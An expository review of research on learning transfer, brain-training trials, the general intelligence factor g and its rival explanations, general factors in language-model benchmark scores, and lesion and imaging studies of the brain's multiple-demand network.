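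In the fourth radiation experiment, the story and the problem were far apart in knowledge domain but close in physical, social and temporal context and in modality. Their functional context differed somewhat, because students encountered the story in a memory test and then needed it to solve a problem. The hint reduced the memory demands without changing these distances, and success rose from 20% to 92%. Here, the distance between knowledge domains was a smaller obstacle than having to recognise the relevant memory without help.

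In a third study, *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) used brief laboratory sessions to teach people the law of large numbers, the principle that large samples are more reliable than small ones. People then used statistical reasoning more often, and better, on everyday problems. The transfer was far in knowledge domain, because people had to apply the principle to subjects other than statistics, but near in place and time, because of the laboratory setting and short delay. People could also state the principle, which should make it easier to transfer than skill at judging rectangles. In *All Other Things Being Equal*, Chen and Klahr (1999) studied 87 children aged seven to ten who learned a comparable rule, which was to design fair experiments by changing one thing at a time. Such a rule is domain-general, but learning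 it gives a child widely useful knowledge without necessarily improving the child's general ability to learn.

In all three studies, transfer is near on most of the contextual dimensions, and in two of them it is far mainly in subject matter. Barnett and Ceci conclude that substantial evidence supports transfer under some conditions, but that researchers haven't tested the critical conditions for many important questions. They also think it is misguided to summarise far transfer with a single effect size. This is a fair criticism of brain-training research, which usually summarises its trials with a single effect size.

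### Training memory and reasoning

Many training programmes try to improve a general capacity directly. The most popular target is *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. It seems promising because people need it for mental arithmetic, following an argument and much else. If practice enlarged it, performance should improve in many domains.

William Chase and Anders Ericsson's study of a single student around 1980 suggests why learning might fail to transfer. The student practised repeating random digits after one hearing, and over many months his limit rose from an ordinary handful to far more than most people can repeat. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits and remember them as running times. When the researchers read him letters instead, his memory was ordinary again. He had learned a technique for digits, but his underlying memory capacity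 seems to have stayed the same.

One student's results can't show how far learning transfers in people generally. Adrian Owen and colleagues ran a much larger trial in 2010, in which thousands of people trained online for several weeks. One group practised reasoning and planning, another practised a wider set of memory and attention tasks, and a control group looked up answers to obscure questions. The trained groups improved at what they practised but showed no convincing transfer to other tests, even fairly similar ones. People trained at home in short sessions, so a supporter of brain training could reply that they trained too little.

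Several smaller trials had reported more encouraging results, but Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) explain in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* why such results deserve suspicion. The median trial in their sample had about 20 people per group. A trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect is about 0.9 standard deviations, or 13 IQ points. Detecting a more plausible effect of 0.3 standard deviations equally reliably would take about 175 people per group, and almost no trial has been that large.

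Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the true effect were 0.1, every significant positive result would be more than six times the true size. When journals publish these results but not trials that find no effect, the average published effect can look impressive even if the training does nothing.

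### Why the control group matters

The choice of control group is another source of bias. A *passive* control group, like Thorndike and Woodworth's eight untrained subjects, takes the tests twice and does nothing in between, which lets researchers subtract the benefit of having seen the test before. But people who have spent weeks training may also expect to improve, try harder the second time, or want to please the researchers. An *active* control group spends the same time on another activity that seems equally worthwhile, so it should share most of these effects.

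Suppose that retaking a reasoning test adds three points to everyone's score, that expecting to improve and trying harder add another three, and that the training itself adds nothing. The trained group then gains six points and a passive control group gains three, so the programme appears to work. An active control group with the same expectations also gains six, so comparing the trained group with this one shows no benefit.

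The bias is likely to be worse for far transfer than for near transfer, relative to the size of the real effect. Enthusiasm alone is unlikely to explain a large improvement at a practised memory task, but it could easily explain a gain of a couple of points on a reasoning test. People in an active control group may still expect less improvement than the trained group, which would leave some bias, or their activity may have benefits of its own, which would hide part of the effect of training.

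Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme pooled trials of working-memory training in a 2016 meta-analysis. People got better at tasks similar to those they had practised, but compared with active control groups, they showed no convincing improvement in reasoning or other remote abilities. Sala (2017) reports a similar contrast for children aged 3 to 16. The average effect was 0.46 standard deviations on skills related to working memory and 0.12 on more remote ones such as mathematics and *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve new problems with little help from prior knowledge. On an IQ scale, these effects would be about seven points and two points.

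In 2019, Sala and colleagues combined multiple meta-analyses. Their first model covered 99 results on whether working-memory training improves memory, which they counted as near transfer. It did, though the size of the improvement depended on the age group. The second model covered 119 results on far transfer to abilities such as reasoning and language. The third added six meta-analyses of video games, music lessons, chess lessons and games that combine mental and physical exercise, for a total of 233 results. The far-transfer effects were initially small or null, and the overall effect was zero when the researchers used only active control groups and corrected for publication bias.

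An average of zero could conceal some programmes that work and others that do harm. Sala and colleagues therefore estimated how much the true effects varied between types of training and groups of people, after allowing for chance, and found that this was also zero. This is a partial answer to Barnett and Ceci, since a single average is less misleading if there is no detectable variation around it. But the estimate covers only the programmes researchers have tried and the tests they chose, mostly after fairly short training, so it can't show that no other training would work.

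The line between near and far transfer is also somewhat arbitrary. Sala and colleagues count memory tests as near transfer for working-memory training, whereas *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies*, a review of trials with older adults, treats broad tests of memory as far. A review using the broader definition of far transfer could report more of it from the same data, but this would not support the claim that memory training makes people better at reasoning or mathematics.

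In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) later reviewed the meta-analyses and also concluded that the overall effect of far transfer is null and varies little or not at all between types of training. Gobet also co-wrote the 2019 analysis, so the review isn't independent confirmation. Still, researchers have found less far transfer as the evidence has become larger and better controlled.

### Does school make people more intelligent?

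Schooling seems to be an exception. Children with higher intelligence scores tend to stay in school longer, so a difference in scores between graduates and early leavers is weak evidence that schooling raises intelligence. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob therefore combined three kinds of study that address this problem. Some controlled for scores from before the extra schooling, some looked at changes in the law that forced pupils to stay longer, and some compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. All three kinds pointed to a gain of a few IQ points for each additional year of school.

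Every design is open to criticism, but they would all have to be wrong in the same direction for schooling to have no effect. It is harder to tell what the extra points represent. An IQ score combines several tests, some of which draw on vocabulary, general knowledge and arithmetic, which schools teach. Pupils also spend years sorting things into categories and following written instructions, which helps prepare them for the more abstract tests. On this reading, the gain is the sum of many near transfers, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected.

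If schooling instead raises Spearman's *g*, the general factor behind the correlations between tests, it should raise scores on every test roughly in proportion to how strongly that test reflects *g*. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary compared these explanations in 2015, using data from Scottish people who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and further tests in old age. An explanation in which education improved particular skills directly fitted the data better than one in which it worked through *g*. The study covered only one group of people, who had not been randomly assigned to different amounts of schooling, so it doesn't settle the dispute. The IQ gains alone can't settle it either, because both explanations predict them.

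The amount of learning probably matters more than any special property of school. A year of school provides hundreds of hours of learning across many subjects, far more than a typical brain-training trial, and teachers spend much of that time on knowledge that students will need for later tasks.

### Weak transfer and general capacities

The evidence counts most heavily against a general component that practice strengthens as exercise strengthens a muscle. If working memory were such a component, training it should have improved reasoning, mathematics and language together. Sala and colleagues also found no far transfer in children or older adults, who might be expected to have the most room for improvement. This counts against the reply that training fails in healthy adults because daily life already exercises their working memory to its limit. There could still be a general component that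 needs years of varied exercise, though schooling offers no clear sign of one.

Weak transfer is compatible with a general capacity that practice can't change. Height, for example, is an advantage in basketball, volleyball and high jump, but playing basketball doesn't make anyone taller. If people differ in some fixed capacity that helps them learn everything, training one skill would leave the others unchanged, as the trials suggest. Weak transfer is also compatible with the view that breadth comes from a large amount of separate learning. A person who has spent thousands of hours on reading, arithmetic, driving and cooking can do all four, even if none of them helped with the others.

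People might also get better at learning itself, as some animals do after many problems of the same type. Most training trials wouldn't detect this, because they test people once at the end and don't measure how quickly those people learn another skill. Thorndike and Woodworth's caveat also applies to these trials.

Detterman (1993) argues that transfer isn't an important part of the explanation of intelligence. He admits that his scepticism about transfer sounds astounding at first, because the progress of civilisation looks like a long history of applying old principles to new situations. Sala and colleagues similarly suggest that people who excel in several fields have higher cognitive ability to begin with, and so acquire knowledge faster in each field. If so, skills could be correlated across a population without any transfer between them. Thorndike and Woodworth had already noted in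 1901 that two abilities might be correlated because of inborn capacities, even if improving one didn't improve the other.

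## Do correlated abilities point to one underlying mechanism?

People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, even though practice at one skill does little to improve very different ones. Spearman noticed this pattern in children's test scores, and psychologists call it the *positive manifold*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between a wide range of human tests at 0.45 to 0.50 and cites studies that found the pattern in many cultures and in orangutans, dogs and deer.

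Test designers build in some of this agreement. *Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017) explains that they keep only questions that correlate positively with the rest of the scale. This selection can explain why the questions within a vocabulary test correlate with each other, but not why vocabulary correlates with a separate test of spatial ability.

### How psychologists extract g

To extract g, researchers give many people several tests and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. They then look for the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. This sum is the first *principal component*. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, its share of the variance is

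(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

When ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.45, the first component accounts for about 51% of the variance. With four tests at the same correlation it accounts for 59%, and with four unrelated tests it still accounts for 25%, so percentages from different numbers of tests aren't directly comparable.

*Factor analysis* is a related method that models only what the tests share. In the example of ten tests, a single factor accounts for 45% of the variance. Each test's correlation with the factor is its *loading*, here √0.45, or about 0.67. Spearman's g is such a factor, and typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in human test scores.

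When all the correlations between tests are positive, the first component gives every test a positive weight. This follows from the algebra, so extracting a general component adds no evidence of a common cause beyond the correlations.

### g as a summary and g as a cause

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), distinguish psychometric g, a summary of the correlations between abilities, from psychological g, which would be a real quantity in the mind or brain that causes them. Hardly anyone disputes psychometric g. Candidates for psychological g include Spearman's "mental energy", processing speed and brain size.

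They illustrate the difference with an imaginary survey of small lakes. Suppose that lakes with cleaner water also have more species and recover better from disturbances, so that a factor analysis yields a strong general factor. Ecologists could explain these correlations by how the parts of each ecosystem support one another, without having to conclude that lakes contain some general lake energy.

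A general mechanism could also exist without producing any correlations. Suppose all the computers in an office have identical processors but differ in their memory and software. The processor is essential to everything they do, but it can't explain why one computer outperforms another, so factor analysis would miss it. Factor analysis would also miss a part of the brain that makes people general if it worked equally well in everyone. The positive manifold is evidence about why people differ, so it bears only indirectly on what makes each of them general.

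### Thomson's thousand processes

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a positive manifold could arise without a general factor. Suppose the mind has 1,000 elementary processes, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to her strength in another. Each test draws on 400 of them at random, and her score is the sum of her strengths in those 400.

Any process in one test has a 40% chance of also being in another, so two tests share about 160 processes. If the strength of each process has a variance of 1, each test score has a variance of 400 and the two scores have a covariance of 160, so their correlation is 160/400 = 0.4. Across ten such tests, the first component explains (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10 = 46% of the variance, which is similar to the share found in people. Yet no process is general, since the chance that a particular process contributes to all ten tests is about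 one in 10,000.

Tests can also draw on different numbers of processes. If one test uses a share p of them and another uses q, their correlation is √p × √q, the same correlation that a single factor with loadings of √p and √q would produce. A test that uses 64% of the processes has a loading of 0.8, and one that uses 16% has a loading of 0.4. Someone who believed in a causal g would interpret the first test's higher loading as a sign that it measures g more purely, but the loading is higher only because the test uses more of the processes.

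*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) points out that no analysis of correlations can therefore decide between Thomson's and Spearman's models. *Measuring mental capacity* fits both models to test scores and also calls them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply that the brain works in radically different ways.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies that Thomson merely restated Spearman's ideas from another starting point, and that Thomson himself disavowed his model as a description of the mind's physical workings. The first point has some merit, because the sum of all 1,000 processes behaves just like g. It correlates with each test at √0.4, or 0.63, which is the test's loading on g. But the sum isn't a mechanism, and no small part of this mind would matter much more than another. Destroying any 100 processes would remove about a tenth of what each test draws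 on.

Van der Maas and colleagues summarise three objections to Thomson's theory raised by the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings, although on Thomson's account a high loading requires many processes. Second, repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate highly. Third, brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas damage to randomly shared processes should affect everything.

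The objection about digits works only if we can tell which processes two tasks share by looking at them, and Thorndike's theory of identical elements has the same problem. The objection about brain damage is more serious, but it counts against the idea that tests sample processes at random, not the idea that they share processes. If language tests mostly share one cluster of processes and spatial tests another, damage to one cluster could impair one kind of test more than the other.

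### Mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help each other grow. They adapt an equation that biologists use for interacting species:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over every ability j other than i.

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it changes. Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach on its own, which depends on resources such as the size and speed of the relevant neural system, and aᵢ determines how quickly it gets there. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. The first part of the equation describes growth that speeds up and then levels off at Kᵢ, and the second adds help from other abilities. People differ in a and K, but M is the same for everyone.

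Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. Suppose there are two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and M is 0.5 in both directions. If both of a child's limits (K) are 10, both abilities settle at 20. A child with a limit of 13 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning reaches 24 in vocabulary and 22 in reasoning, so her advantage in vocabulary has improved her reasoning too. If the two limits vary independently and by the same amount across children, the adult abilities correlate at 0.8. With ten abilities, the correlations are still about 0.42 when every M is only 0.07.

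Such links are plausible. For instance, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies, which let her use her memory more efficiently. Some abilities also compete, if only for time, but van der Maas and colleagues say the positive manifold persists despite a fair amount of competition. They also argue that mutualism explains why tests in early childhood predict later intelligence poorly.

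Training one ability does little for the others. Abilities could still help each other grow, but through links too weak for a trial to detect. In the example with ten abilities, holding one ten points higher would eventually raise each of the others by only about 1.6 points, and this might take years. The null results for working-memory training still count against strong links, at least over a few weeks.

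### Process overlap theory

Thomson assumed that tests draw on processes at random. In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, according to which tests of all kinds draw disproportionately on *executive processes*, such as keeping a goal in mind, updating working memory and resisting distraction. A vocabulary test and a mental-rotation test need different specialised processes, but both need some of the executive ones.

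Kovacs and Conway also treat executive processes as a bottleneck, so strength elsewhere can't compensate for weakness there. Suppose a woman answers a question correctly only when both an executive and a specialised process succeed. If, on hard questions, her executive processes succeed 50% of the time, her verbal processes 90% and her spatial processes 60%, she answers 45% of the verbal questions and 30% of the spatial ones correctly. Perfect verbal processes would raise her verbal score only to 50%, but executive processes that succeeded 90% of the time would raise her scores to 81% and 54%. Differences in executive processes therefore affect every test.

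*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) groups process overlap theory with Thomson's theory and mutualism, because all three accept g as a summary but deny that it is a single cause. Of the three, process overlap theory comes closest to proposing a dedicated component, since a few of its processes are general, but these don't seem to form a single unit. Anderson describes research by Akira Miyake and colleagues that separated three executive functions: inhibiting responses, switching between tasks and updating working memory. The correlations between them were only 0.42 to 0.63. In a follow-up, only updating predicted intelligence, though other studies have found links with the other two.

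### The case for a causal g

Supporters of a causal g point out that the factor is highly consistent. According to Krakauer, researchers who extracted g from independently constructed sets of tests found correlations above 0.95 between the results. g also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. According to an article in The Psychologist, about half the variance in intelligence scores is stable from age 11 to about 80, and both genes and environment contribute substantially to the differences between people.

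These findings make it hard to dismiss g as an arbitrary product of the statistics, but they don't show that it is a single cause. In Thomson's model, total scores from two different sets of ten tests would correlate at 0.87, and the factors behind them would correlate almost perfectly, because both sets estimate the same sum of processes. If the thousand processes were partly heritable, stable and useful at work, their sum would be too.

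Better evidence comes from tasks so simple that knowledge and strategy should hardly matter. In an *inspection time* task, two lines appear briefly before another image covers them, and the person says which is longer. The researcher varies how long the lines are visible to find the shortest exposure at which the person is right about 70% of the time. Anderson reports that people with shorter inspection times tend to have higher IQs, with a correlation of around 0.5. He compares the brain to a computer, which runs every program faster with a faster processor.

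A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variance in IQ. But if inspection time correlates with g at 0.5, Thomson's theory implies that the task draws on about a quarter of all mental processes, which seems like a lot for comparing two lines. Critics reply that people may use strategies even on this task. Anderson also concedes that most versions of the speed theory don't explain why speed would affect some mental processes and not others.

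Anderson also argues that speed explains differences between people of the same age, while executive functions explain why children become more capable with age. In his studies of children, inspection time was more closely related to IQ, and reaction time, which involves choosing a response, was more closely related to mental age. If he is right, at least two mechanisms underlie what intelligence tests measure on a single scale.

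Even if g is a cause of the correlations, as Spearman argued against Thomson, it need not have its own part of the brain. Some researchers identify it with a network of frontal and parietal regions, but if the cause were faster processing by neurons throughout the brain, it would have no particular location.

### What could separate the explanations?

Correlations measured at a single time can't separate these theories, so researchers need to see what happens when something changes. If a single cause produces g, strengthening it should improve scores on every test at about the same time, roughly in proportion to each test's loading on g. On Thomson's account, training should help only with tests that share the trained processes. Under mutualism, improvement should spread gradually from one ability to others. The Scottish data on schooling fitted improvement in particular skills better than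 improvement through g, but they show how education raised scores, not what produced the correlations.

Studies that follow the same children for years offer another test. If mutualism is right, correlations should begin low and strengthen as abilities develop, and among children who reason equally well now, those with larger vocabularies should later improve faster at reasoning. If one fixed capacity drives both abilities, vocabulary should have no such effect of its own.

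*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* suggests using individual patterns of scores to distinguish Thomson's model from a pure one-factor model. In a pure one-factor model, a person's g fixes her expected score on every test, so most combinations of expected scores are impossible. Thomson's model has no such restriction if there are more elementary processes than tests. The suggestion is tentative, and measurement error and abilities specific to single tests would make the difference harder to detect.

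### General factors in language models

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models by treating each model as a person and each *benchmark*, or standard set of questions, as a mental test. Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 3,862 models from a public website in March 2024. They removed near-duplicates, which left 591 models, and analyzed scores on 12 tests of mathematics, common sense, reading and specialist knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

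That is more than in people, partly because of better measurement. The typical test had about 300 questions, and language models don't get tired. The six shortest tests still had an average correlation of 0.63, higher than the human average. But nine of the 12 tests came from a single collection of multiple-choice questions, and the three tests of specialist knowledge were practically the same test, correlating at 0.98 or 0.99. The set contained no spatial tests and no good measure of fluid intelligence. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only learned achievement.

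In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance, with all ten loadings above 0.76. They take this as a sign that the benchmarks are redundant. They also gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology. The combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but one test, a set of picture puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the strength of the general factor depends on which tests researchers include.

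### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer asked whether the general component had changed over time. He used four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming, and analysed models from each period separately.

| Release period | Models | Variance in first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
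| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that laboratories took the same approach, using larger networks and more data, until early 2024, when they began to specialise. The newest group includes models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

The final figure is almost uninformative because it comes from only four models. Krakauer tested the larger groups by shuffling the scores on each benchmark, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks. With seven models, the first component explained at least 64% of the variance in 5% of the shuffles. Figures that high are even more likely to arise by chance with four models, so the newest group is compatible with a strong general factor or with none. Krakauer acknowledges that he couldn't apply the shuffling test to this group or confirm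 a second factor.

He has somewhat better evidence from five benchmarks, on which the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. But the average score also rose from 59% to 80%. As models approach full marks on a test, the differences between them shrink and chance errors matter more, so correlations can fall without any change in how general the models are.

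Krakauer also reports that most of the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks were negative after he subtracted the first component, but this doesn't show, as he concludes, that models gain some skills at the expense of others. Subtracting the first component from five equally correlated tests always leaves correlations of −0.25 between them, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two positive correlations he found, between competition mathematics and advanced science and between school mathematics and programming, are more interesting because the subtraction doesn't explain them.

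### Why models' scores go together

Newer language models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so combining old and new models creates correlations between skills that might be unrelated among models of the same age. Krakauer corrected for this by estimating each benchmark's trend over time and analysing how far each model fell above or below it. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance dropped from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. Time therefore explains only part of the general factor. But the correction doesn't account for differences in size or training budget between models released in the same month.

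Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. A developer who collects more of this text, or filters it better, may improve a model's performance in history, law and programming together, even if the model uses separate knowledge for each. Many developers also start from the same pretrained network and adapt it. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates partly by comparing names and sizes, but two models with different names can still be adapted from the same network.

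Developers tune their models for the benchmarks that customers and competitors look at, whereas nobody breeds people to do well on a particular set of intelligence tests. A well-funded laboratory can tune for a dozen benchmarks at once, which makes its models look good on all of them.

Benchmarks also overlap in the way Thomson described. Most require a model to understand written English, follow instructions and answer in the expected format. A model that often fails to give a single letter when asked to choose between A, B, C and D will lose marks in both law and medicine.

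Ilić and Gignac found that a language model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, correlated at 0.54 with its general factor score, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. Developers, unlike psychologists, can also change a suspected cause directly. In an experiment Ilić and Gignac cite, Google trained versions of its PaLM 2 model with between 4 and 16 billion parameters, and the larger versions generally did better across 27 benchmarks. Size therefore appears to be a common cause of success on many tests, but it is a property of the whole network.

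Serpico and Frixione conclude that AI researchers can't safely rely on g as a guide to building general systems, and that adding a general-purpose mechanism may be the wrong strategy. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Researchers can't infer a dedicated mechanism from a strong general factor, but Thomson's model doesn't show that such a mechanism would fail if someone built it.

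## Has general cognition been located in the human brain?

Neuroscientists have looked for a physical basis for general cognition in the brain. The best-developed proposal comes from the Cambridge psychologist John Duncan, who argues that fluid intelligence depends on the multiple-demand network, a set of regions roughly behind the forehead and under the crown of the head. Others think that general ability depends on how the whole brain is connected, or that people can think about any subject because they have language.

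### The multiple-demand network

The standard map of Duncan's network comes from a 2013 study by Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher. As Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017) describe it in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, 40 people in a scanner did easy and hard versions of seven tasks, including arithmetic and remembering locations. The map consists of the frontal and parietal regions that were more active during the hard versions, largely regardless of the task.

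Fedorenko and her co-authors analysed each person's brain separately because brains differ in layout. Averaging across people could mix one person's arithmetic region with another's spatial region and make an area look general when it isn't general in anyone. In 2020 Moataz Assem, Duncan and colleagues drew a finer map with scans from the Human Connectome Project, a public collection of data from about 1,200 young adults. They found a core of small, closely connected patches in each hemisphere, surrounded by regions that responded in the same way but more weakly. Even these scans can't show that individual neurons are general, because each point in a scan covers many thousands of neurons, and some of them could process arithmetic while their neighbours process locations.

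Duncan thinks the network divides a complex problem into simpler steps and focuses the rest of the brain on the current one. For example, someone looking for the missing figure in a visual puzzle might work out its shape first, then its shading, then its size. Every difficult task requires something like this, which would explain why the network is active in so many of them.

Tschentscher and colleagues tested this idea on 36 people. Before each run, participants memorised either two or four rules. Each rule paired a geometric cue with a picture, so a triangle might mean "press the key when you see the dog". Pictures then appeared once a second in 29-second blocks. Only one rule applied in each block, so the number of rules memorised didn't change what people had to do at any moment. Yet those with lower intelligence scores missed more targets in the four-rule runs, and their multiple-demand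 regions responded less to relevant pictures. All 36 participants recalled every rule correctly before and after each run, so the difficulty was in applying the rules rather than remembering them.

This fits Duncan's account but is weak evidence for it. People made errors on only 1 to 4% of the critical pictures, and poor attention could cause a weaker brain response as easily as result from it. The network's response was also weaker in the harder runs, although researchers originally identified the network because its activity rises with difficulty. Tschentscher and colleagues explain the drop as a loss of focus. They may be right, but a theory that can explain both higher and lower activity in harder tasks is difficult to test with scans.

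### Damage to the network

If the network is necessary for fluid intelligence, people with more damage to it should be worse at unfamiliar puzzles. Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues found this in 2010 in 80 people with brain lesions. Duncan's group later repeated the analysis with 32 patients in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022). Both studies used the Culture Fair test, a set of timed visual puzzles.

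In the second study, the correlation between IQ and the volume of damage to the network was −0.53. The total volume of brain damage correlated with IQ at only −0.19, so the location of the damage seemed to matter more than its size. Nine of the 32 patients had also taken part in the 2010 study. Without them, the correlation was −0.39, which is still consistent with Duncan's theory, but the estimate is much less precise.

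Smith and colleagues also gave the patients tasks that resemble everyday life. In one, the patients imagined they were at a job interview at a hotel and had nine minutes to divide equally between three kinds of paperwork. On average, their times differed from an equal split by a total of 335 seconds, compared with 158 for healthy people. Another task asked them to judge what to do in short stories about everyday situations. The patients did worse than healthy people on both tasks, even after the researchers allowed for differences in IQ, but the amount of damage to the multiple-demand network didn't significantly predict their scores. Scores on one lifelike task also did little to predict scores on another.

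Smith and colleagues suggest that lifelike tasks draw on so many processes that damage almost anywhere can disrupt them. If so, people need more than the network to cope with new situations. But 32 patients are too few to show that the network is irrelevant. The correlation between network damage and errors on the stories was 0.28, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6.

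### A larger study disagrees

In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) studied 227 patients with a stroke, tumour or other lesion on one side of the brain, and 165 healthy people. Everyone attempted 12 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, choosing the figure that completes each pattern.

| Group | People | Average score out of 12 |
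|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 165 | 8.67 |
| Left frontal damage | 69 | 7.71 |
| Right frontal damage | 77 | 6.49 |
| Left damage outside the frontal lobe | 39 | 8.00 |
| Right damage outside the frontal lobe | 42 | 8.14 |

After adjustment for age and estimated IQ before the injury, only the patients with frontal damage did significantly worse than healthy people. Patients with damage on the right did worse than those with damage on the left.

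The researchers then looked for an effect of damage to the multiple-demand network. Among the 176 patients with suitable scans, those whose lesions touched the network did not score significantly differently from the others. This is much weaker evidence against Duncan than it sounds, because 153 patients had some damage to the network and only 23 had none. A comparison between groups of these sizes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, or between one and two problems out of 12. It would probably miss a deficit as small as the one that followed left frontal damage. The comparison also treated a lesion that barely touched the network the same as one that destroyed a large part of it.

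Cipolotti and colleagues therefore also measured the extent of the damage, and found no effect there either. However, they measured it as the percentage of each lesion that lay inside the network. On this measure, a 2-millilitre lesion entirely within the network scores 100%. A 40-millilitre lesion with 12 millilitres inside the network scores only 30%, although it has destroyed six times as much of the network. Smith and colleagues instead used the volume of damage, which seems a better test of Duncan's theory.

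The parietal lobe is a bigger problem for Duncan. Among the 2010 study's parietal patients, the volume of damage to the network correlated with test scores at −0.65, but Cipolotti and colleagues point out that only nine patients in the study had purely parietal damage. In their own 20 patients with damage to one parietal lobe, the correlation was −0.06. They had excluded anyone with neglect, a failure to notice one side of space that often follows right parietal damage. This was reasonable, since such patients might fail a visual puzzle just because they miss part of it, but it may also have left out some of the people whose parietal damage was most harmful.

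The 2010 evidence was also weaker for frontal damage than it first appeared. Among the 44 patients with purely frontal lesions, damage to the network no longer had a significant effect once the researchers accounted for frontal damage outside it.

Lesion studies disagree partly because strokes follow blood vessels, so they tend to damage neighbouring regions together. If reasoning depends on region A, and almost every stroke in A also reaches region B, B will seem to matter too. Cipolotti and colleagues tried to correct for this by treating the brain as a network of small blocks of tissue. They used one set of links to record which blocks were damaged in the same patients and another to record which damage went with low scores. A statistical model then separated the two patterns. When they simulated deficits with known locations and applied them to the real lesions, their method recovered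 the locations better than a standard one.

With the real scores, the method mainly identified the right middle and inferior frontal gyri, two folds on the side of the frontal lobe, and nearby areas. The right parietal lobe contributed weakly. The multiple-demand network includes parts of the same frontal cortex, and when the researchers analysed the network's regions separately, damage to one of its right frontal regions did predict lower scores. They accept that their results don't rule out Duncan's proposal. The two groups agree that frontal damage makes people worse at unfamiliar puzzles, but disagree about whether the parietal regions matter and whether Duncan's map identifies the correct parts of the frontal lobe.

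### Different tests point to different places

In 2010, Jan Gläscher and colleagues mapped g using a large sample of patients and the Wechsler scales, a common set of intelligence tests. They linked it mainly to the left hemisphere, including the frontal pole, at the front of the brain, and the white matter that connects frontal and parietal regions. White matter consists of the long fibres between brain areas, so damage to it can disconnect intact regions.

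The choice of test probably explains part of the difference between left and right. Several Wechsler tests draw on vocabulary and general knowledge, which depend heavily on the left hemisphere in most people. These tests can also miss a frontal deficit, because someone may still know what a word means after losing much of the ability to solve new kinds of problems. In a 1995 study that Cipolotti and colleagues describe, Duncan and two co-authors found three patients with frontal damage whose Culture Fair scores were far below their Wechsler scores.

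But this can't be the whole explanation, because different reasoning tests also give conflicting results. In an earlier, smaller study by Cipolotti's group, right frontal damage impaired performance on Raven's matrices, while left frontal damage impaired performance on a verbal reasoning test. Damage to a component that served reasoning in every domain should impair both. However, in the 2022 study, patients with right frontal damage also made more errors on a verbal task that required them to suppress an obvious answer, so some frontal functions seem to apply to more than one kind of material.

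Even Raven's matrices may not measure one ability. Patients with right frontal damage fell furthest behind those with left frontal damage on three problems that involve noticing how a pattern progresses. The gap was smallest on problems that involve adding or subtracting parts of figures. The test had only 12 problems, so this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a low score reflects a loss of general ability.

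### Theories of the whole brain

In 2007 the psychologists Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed *parieto-frontal integration theory*, based on 37 imaging studies. They describe reasoning as a sequence of stages. Regions at the back of the brain process what a person sees or hears, and the parietal lobe turns this information into a more abstract form. The parietal and frontal lobes then generate and test possible answers. Finally, the anterior cingulate, a region on the brain's inner surface, helps select one response and suppress the others.

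If each stage is necessary, damage to any of them should lower fluid intelligence. Cipolotti and colleagues found no such effect outside the frontal lobes. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it might be, because they excluded patients with serious perceptual problems, in whom the first stage had failed. But their result does suggest that some of the posterior activity in brain scans reflects looking at the puzzle rather than solving it.

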